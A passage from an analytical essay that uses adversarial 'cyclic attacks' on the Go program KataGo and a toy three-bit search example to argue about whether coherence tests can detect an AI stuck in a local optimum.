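The best-known version is the *cyclic attack*, in which the attacker lets the program build a ring of connected stones and gradually surrounds it. The program does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training a program on hand-built positions showing the attack, repeatedly training attackers and defenders against each other, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack.

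These results show that a program can become much better than any human on average and still have a flaw that people can exploit. They are at least two years old, so they don't show whether the best current programs have the same weakness. The flaw likely persists because Go programs learn mostly by playing against themselves. If neither side has learned to attack a ring of stones, building one doesn't lose games, so the program doesn't learn to avoid it, just as birds had no chance to evolve a resistance to shiny car bumpers.

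But the case doesn't refute the claim that a capable agent would correct its own flaws, because KataGo searches for good moves and can't look for weaknesses in its own design and rewrite itself. Losing in this way doesn't require circular preferences either. KataGo's objective is to win throughout, but it misjudges certain positions. Its failures would look highly coherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure. If the test is winning, and KataGo wins less than 3 per cent of the time, its error-incoherence is below 3 per cent.

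### Could these tests detect a local optimum?

The three-bit example lets us try each test on a search known to get stuck. Steepest ascent can stop at 000 even though its preferences are perfectly consistent, so low rates of circular preference in language models are not evidence that the models have escaped local optima.

Random error can point in the wrong direction. Take 111 as the target and treat each bit as a test:

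| How the search runs | Share of runs ending at 111 | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always starts at 000 | 0% | 0% |
| Starts at a random string | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps the best of seven random starts | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The permanently stuck search looks the most coherent, and the search that almost always finds the global optimum looks the least coherent. High variance between runs can suggest that there are several local optima, since different runs may end at different ones. But random errors also produce variance, as they did in the networks that imitated an optimiser, which had only one optimum to find.

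An attack gives more specific information about where a search fails. An opponent who could choose the starting string would always choose 000 or one of its neighbours. The attacks on KataGo similarly revealed positions where it played badly even though better moves existed. They could not show whether its training had settled in a local optimum, lacked the right positions, or used a network that could not represent the right judgement. Tseng and colleagues' defences changed the training positions and the network, but neither change was enough, so the cause is still unknown.
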